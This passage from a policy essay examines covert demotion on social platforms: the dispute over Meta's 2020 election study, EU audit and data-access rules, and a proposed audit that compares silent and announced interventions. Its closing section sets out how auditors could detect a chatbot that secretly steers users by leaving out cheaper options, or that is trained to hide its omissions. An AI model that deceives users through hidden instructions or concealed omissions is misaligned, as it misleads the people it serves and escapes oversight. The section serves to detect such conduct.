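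(40 × x + 51 × 0.76x) / 91 = 59.1

This gives an x of about 68, so the normal algorithm would have reduced untrustworthy content by about 32% instead of 41%. The true figure could be quite different because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently, the calculation assumes that the measures did not affect the chronological feed, and a surge in false claims after the election may have hidden part of the measures' effect.

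The original researchers replied that they had compared the chronological feed with the ranking Facebook used at the time, and that their overall conclusions stood. They also said they had acknowledged in their paper that changes to the algorithm could affect the interpretation, according to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*. Meta said it had been forthcoming about the measures. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, said that Facebook had announced the change publicly but that the researchers had not discussed it widely. *Science*, which had published the study, ran an editorial about the dispute, though its editor-in-chief thought the study needed no correction, according to a Wall Street Journal extract in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*.

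The paper's caveat was accurate but too general to tell readers what happened. *Reply to González-Bailón et al* objects that none of the project's original publications explicitly mentioned the emergency measures. There is no evidence that Meta introduced the measures to influence the study, and the election is enough to explain them. Bagchi and colleagues warn only that a company could change its algorithm to look better if it knew researchers were studying it.

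A later paper from the same project supports the complaint about missing information. In *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook*, González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2024) traced about a billion posts that American adults had shared. Daily views of widely shared misinformation fell from about 50 million in July to almost zero just before the election, then jumped the day after it. The academics asked Meta for more details of the emergency measures but did not get them, so they pieced together a timeline from public sources. Four years after the election, researchers still disagreed about when the measures had begun to have an effect. The 2024 paper dates the first intensive period from 9 October to 10 December, whereas Bagchi and colleagues saw a change from 3 November.

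David Lazer told Northeastern Global News that Facebook had "pulled many switches" and that nobody could say which one mattered. But the project's data did reveal a gap in the regular penalties for repeated falsehoods. Facebook had not yet extended them to individual users, who started 89% of the roughly 114,000 widely shared posts that fact-checkers had rated false. The data included private posts, which outsiders could not have counted.

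Random assignment makes groups comparable, but it can't stop the platform from changing what one of the groups receives. Platforms should therefore keep a dated register of ranking changes, listing the users affected and the expected effect, and file each entry with an outside body before making the change. With such a register, Guess and colleagues could have analysed the days before the emergency measures separately. If the intensive period began on 9 October, there were only 15 such days, which would have been a good reason to extend the experiment.

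### What EU law gives auditors and researchers

Under Article 37 of the Digital Services Act, the largest platforms must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor checks whether the company meets its duties under the Act, including the duty to send notices, and gives a positive or negative opinion. The company must then follow the auditor's recommendations or explain why it hasn't. An auditor must not have sold the company other services related to the audited matters in the previous year, and may not audit the same company for more than ten years in a row.

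A compliance audit can miss covert demotion if it draws its cases from the company's list of demotions, because the list omits any demotion that the company doesn't classify as one. An auditor could check 200 cases from the list and find that every author received a notice, even if other authors were demoted without one. The audit also doesn't have to measure how much reach anyone lost.

Article 40 lets regulators demand data and explanations of how ranking systems work. It also lets approved researchers apply for data that isn't public to study risks to society in the EU. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and be able to protect the data. The detailed rules, in force since October 2025, give examples of data researchers can request, including records of what individual users saw and the results of product tests. But a company can ask for changes to a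 request if it doesn't have the data, or if sharing it would endanger security or trade secrets. Article 40 doesn't oblige platforms to run experiments for researchers.

Neither article appears to have led to a published estimate of how much demotion reduces reach. The public database of moderation decisions can't be used to make one either. Papaevangelou and Votta (2025), in *Trading nuance for scale?*, analysed 439 million of its entries from eight platforms and found that 99% of the decisions applied across the whole EU and its partner countries in the European Economic Area. Platforms don't have to report the language of a post, so the database can't be used to check whether they restrict posts in some languages more than others.

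Much of the European Commission's enforcement against X has been about access to data. In December 2025 it fined the company €120 million, partly because X had obstructed researchers who wanted public data, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*. According to the Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), X responded by promising to give eligible researchers free access to public data, process their applications faster and stop forbidding them to collect such data automatically. The board of national regulators considered the plan insufficient, particularly its audit measures, but the Commission accepted it in July 2026 after clarifying several points. X has six months to carry out the plan and must then submit an independent audit.

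In a separate case about X's ranking, the European Commission announced in January 2026 that an investigation begun in 2023 would also cover X's duty to manage the risks of its recommendations (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*). Those include the risks of switching to a system based on Grok, according to PPC Land's *Europe confronts X over Grok risks*. The Commission does not appear to have reached a decision on this part of the investigation by early December 2026.

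The European Commission can get platforms' internal records. It used TikTok's internal data and documents to reach a preliminary finding that the app's design was addictive (Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, *European Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*). In November 2026 it also reached a preliminary finding against TikTok's main feed, over what it calls a "rabbit hole effect" (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*). The Commission could use the same powers to investigate what a platform hides, although both of these cases concern what TikTok gives people too much of.

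### What published code leaves out

Publishing code is no substitute for such access, because three other things determine what X's code does to a particular post.

| Missing piece | What it determines | What outsiders can't tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| The production model's learned weights | The predicted reactions behind each score | Whether the model gives posts about strikes low scores |
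| Live settings | The penalties and thresholds in use today | Whether a penalty takes off 5% of a score or 95% |
| Label data | The posts and accounts with each label | Whether a spam label covers a hundred accounts or a million |

Even someone with all three would need the platform's logs to know which other posts were competing for a place in each reader's feed.

### An audit for covert influence

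No law requires the kind of audit proposed here, which extends experiments on disclosed nudges to platforms' own systems. It begins with a log of visibility decisions. Each entry records the post's score and position with and without the penalty, the rule or label responsible, the version of the ranking model, and whether the platform told the author. A complete log would have 1.7 trillion entries a day if 100 million people each opened a feed ten times a day and the system considered 1,700 posts each time. Recording one feed in 10,000 would still provide 170 million entries a day.

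Such a log would not show that a model has learned to score a topic low. Auditors could detect this by keeping a fixed set of old posts and having every new version of the model score them for the same simulated readers. If a new version lowers the scores of posts about town budgets by 30% and leaves the rest unchanged, the auditors know when the change happened and can ask why.

The platform would also run a holdback for each penalty, exempting some posts or readers to measure the penalty's effect. If it lifts the penalty for only a few readers, the posts they see have already lost most of their chances to spread. Exempting a post for everyone lets the platform also count the readers the post gains through sharing. Some posts, such as threats, are too dangerous to exempt, so this method is better suited to labels like clickbait or low quality.

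Auditors would then examine the company's product tests to find out whether complaints decide which changes it launches. They could look for pairs of changes that did equally well on the company's main goal, but where the company launched only one. People who don't know which one was launched would then judge which change users would notice less. Suppose there are 40 such pairs, and the company launched the less noticeable change in 31. If noticeability made no difference, the company would favour the less noticeable change at least this often in fewer than one in a thousand audits. Auditors could then check the company's records of why it rejected the other changes to see whether complaints were the reason.

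### Silent and announced versions of the same measure

The last part of the audit compares no intervention, an unannounced intervention and an announced one. Suppose a platform randomly divides 30,000 readers into three equal groups. It demotes posts about a strike by the same amount for two of the groups, and tells only one of those two groups. Auditors count how many of these posts each person reads in a month, including any they search for. They then repeat the experiment with clickbait instead of posts about the strike.

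| Group | Strike posts read per person | Clickbait posts read per person |
|---|---|---|
| No demotion | 20 | 20 |
| Silent demotion | 12 | 12 |
| Announced demotion | 17 | 12.5 |

The share of the effect that depends on secrecy is:

D = 1 − (effect when announced ÷ effect when silent)

For the strike, D is 1 − 3/8, or about 63%, because readers who knew about the demotion went looking for the posts. For clickbait, D is 1 − 7.5/8, or about 6%, so the platform could announce that demotion and lose almost none of its effect.

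Earlier experiments suggest that D varies widely. It was about 43% when a banner warned people of a biased search ranking, 50% when they saw a chatbot's instructions, and close to zero for a preselected option on a medical form. It can also be negative if people trust the platform and take the announcement as a reason to avoid the posts.

However, an announcement can itself change behaviour by drawing attention to the subject. It would help to add a fourth group that gets the same notice but no demotion. The notice could truthfully say that the platform shows some users fewer posts about the strike. If people in this group read 22 strike posts, the announced demotion reduced reading by 5 posts rather than 3, and D falls to about 38%. Without this group, auditors would attribute to secrecy an effect that partly came from the notice.

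A high D doesn't prove that a measure is wrong. The same comparison can test the best argument for secrecy, that spammers evade restrictions they know about. Suppose suspected spammers each send 100 spam messages without a restriction, 40 under a silent one and 90 under an announced one, including messages from any new accounts they open. Secrecy then accounts for 50 of the 60 messages prevented, or 83% of the benefit, which gives the platform evidence for keeping it. If the announced restriction also reduced the number to about 40, the argument would fail.

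Detecting small changes in opinion takes far more people. An experiment needs about 17,000 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.03 standard deviations, which is close to the effect in the eight-week chatbot experiment. Detecting that an announcement halves such an effect takes about 70,000 per group. People who received the notice can also tell people who were not supposed to know. Assigning whole towns or groups of friends to the same version would reduce this problem but require an even larger experiment.

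### Privacy, gaming, cost and independence

A log of what people saw can reveal their politics, health and sexuality. In the 2020 project, researchers could examine the spread of individual posts only if users had shared them at least 100 times. González-Bailón and colleagues report that these posts made up 1.2% of all shared posts and received 54.5% of the views of shared posts. A similar threshold in an audit of demotion would exclude many of the small accounts least able to prove they had lost reach. It would be better to let auditors analyse the full log on the platform's computers and take away only averages for large groups.

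The silent group raises a problem of consent, as the secret experiment on r/ChangeMyView did. Auditors should test only measures that the platform already applies silently, so that nobody in the experiment faces a new hidden influence. They should recruit people who have agreed to take part in studies of this general kind, and tell them afterwards what happened. Volunteers may be more suspicious than other users, which could make the difference between silent and announced measures look too small.

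A company might also behave better while auditors are watching. The log should therefore run all year, and auditors should choose which days to examine only after those days have passed. Each night, the platform could send the regulator a digital fingerprint of that day's log, a short code that would no longer match if anyone edited the log later. A company could still record false entries. Comparing the log with feeds that volunteers donate would catch some of these, because a post can't have been hidden from someone whose browser displayed it.

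Audits cost money for storage and staff, and experiments that spare posts from a penalty expose some readers to material the platform considers bad. These burdens are reasonable for a company with hundreds of millions of users but not for a small forum, which could just publish its rules and notify everyone it restricts.

Independence is harder to secure because the company controls the data and, under Article 37, pays the auditor. Meta funded the 2020 research and supplied 12 co-authors of the disputed study, although it had no right to approve the paper before publication. Wagner called the arrangement "independence by permission". Critics add that findings are hard to replicate when academics rely on a platform's own classifiers. In *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*, González-Bailón and Lazer (2025) strongly reject the charge that the project gave Meta control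 over how it coded variables, but they agree that companies have too much power over access to data.

Getting access is a harder problem for auditors than funding or reliance on the company's classifiers. A regulator could choose the auditor and bill the platform, and auditors could label a random sample of posts themselves to check the company's categories. But if the company can refuse an experiment, it can avoid the test most likely to embarrass it, so the regulator also needs the power to order one.

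### Auditing a chatbot

Auditors can adapt the same method to a chatbot that steers people by leaving things out. Suppose a developer secretly instructs it to favour one bank's loans. Auditors can ask the chatbot the same 1,000 questions with and without the instruction, repeating each question several times because the answers vary. If 800 answers mention a cheaper loan without the instruction and only 300 do with it, the instruction removed the cheaper loan from about 500. Auditors don't need other companies' models to judge whether the answers are complete.

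To measure the effect on people, the developer would randomly give each user the chatbot without the instruction, with it, or with it and a clear disclosure. Suppose 20% of the first group choose the bank's loan, 50% of the second and 35% of the third. The instruction then raises the share by 30 percentage points when hidden and 15 when disclosed, so half of its effect depends on secrecy.

An omission that comes from training is harder to isolate because there is no instruction to remove. Auditors can compare the model before and after a round of training, but each round changes many things at once. They could isolate the cause better by training two copies that differ only in the suspected feedback, but this may be affordable only for small models.

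Auditors can also test the people or models whose ratings guide a chatbot's training. They could write pairs of answers that leave out the same fact, where only one includes a note that something is missing. If the graders score the answer without the note at 4.5 out of 5 and the one with it at 4.1, training on those scores will push the chatbot towards hiding its omissions.
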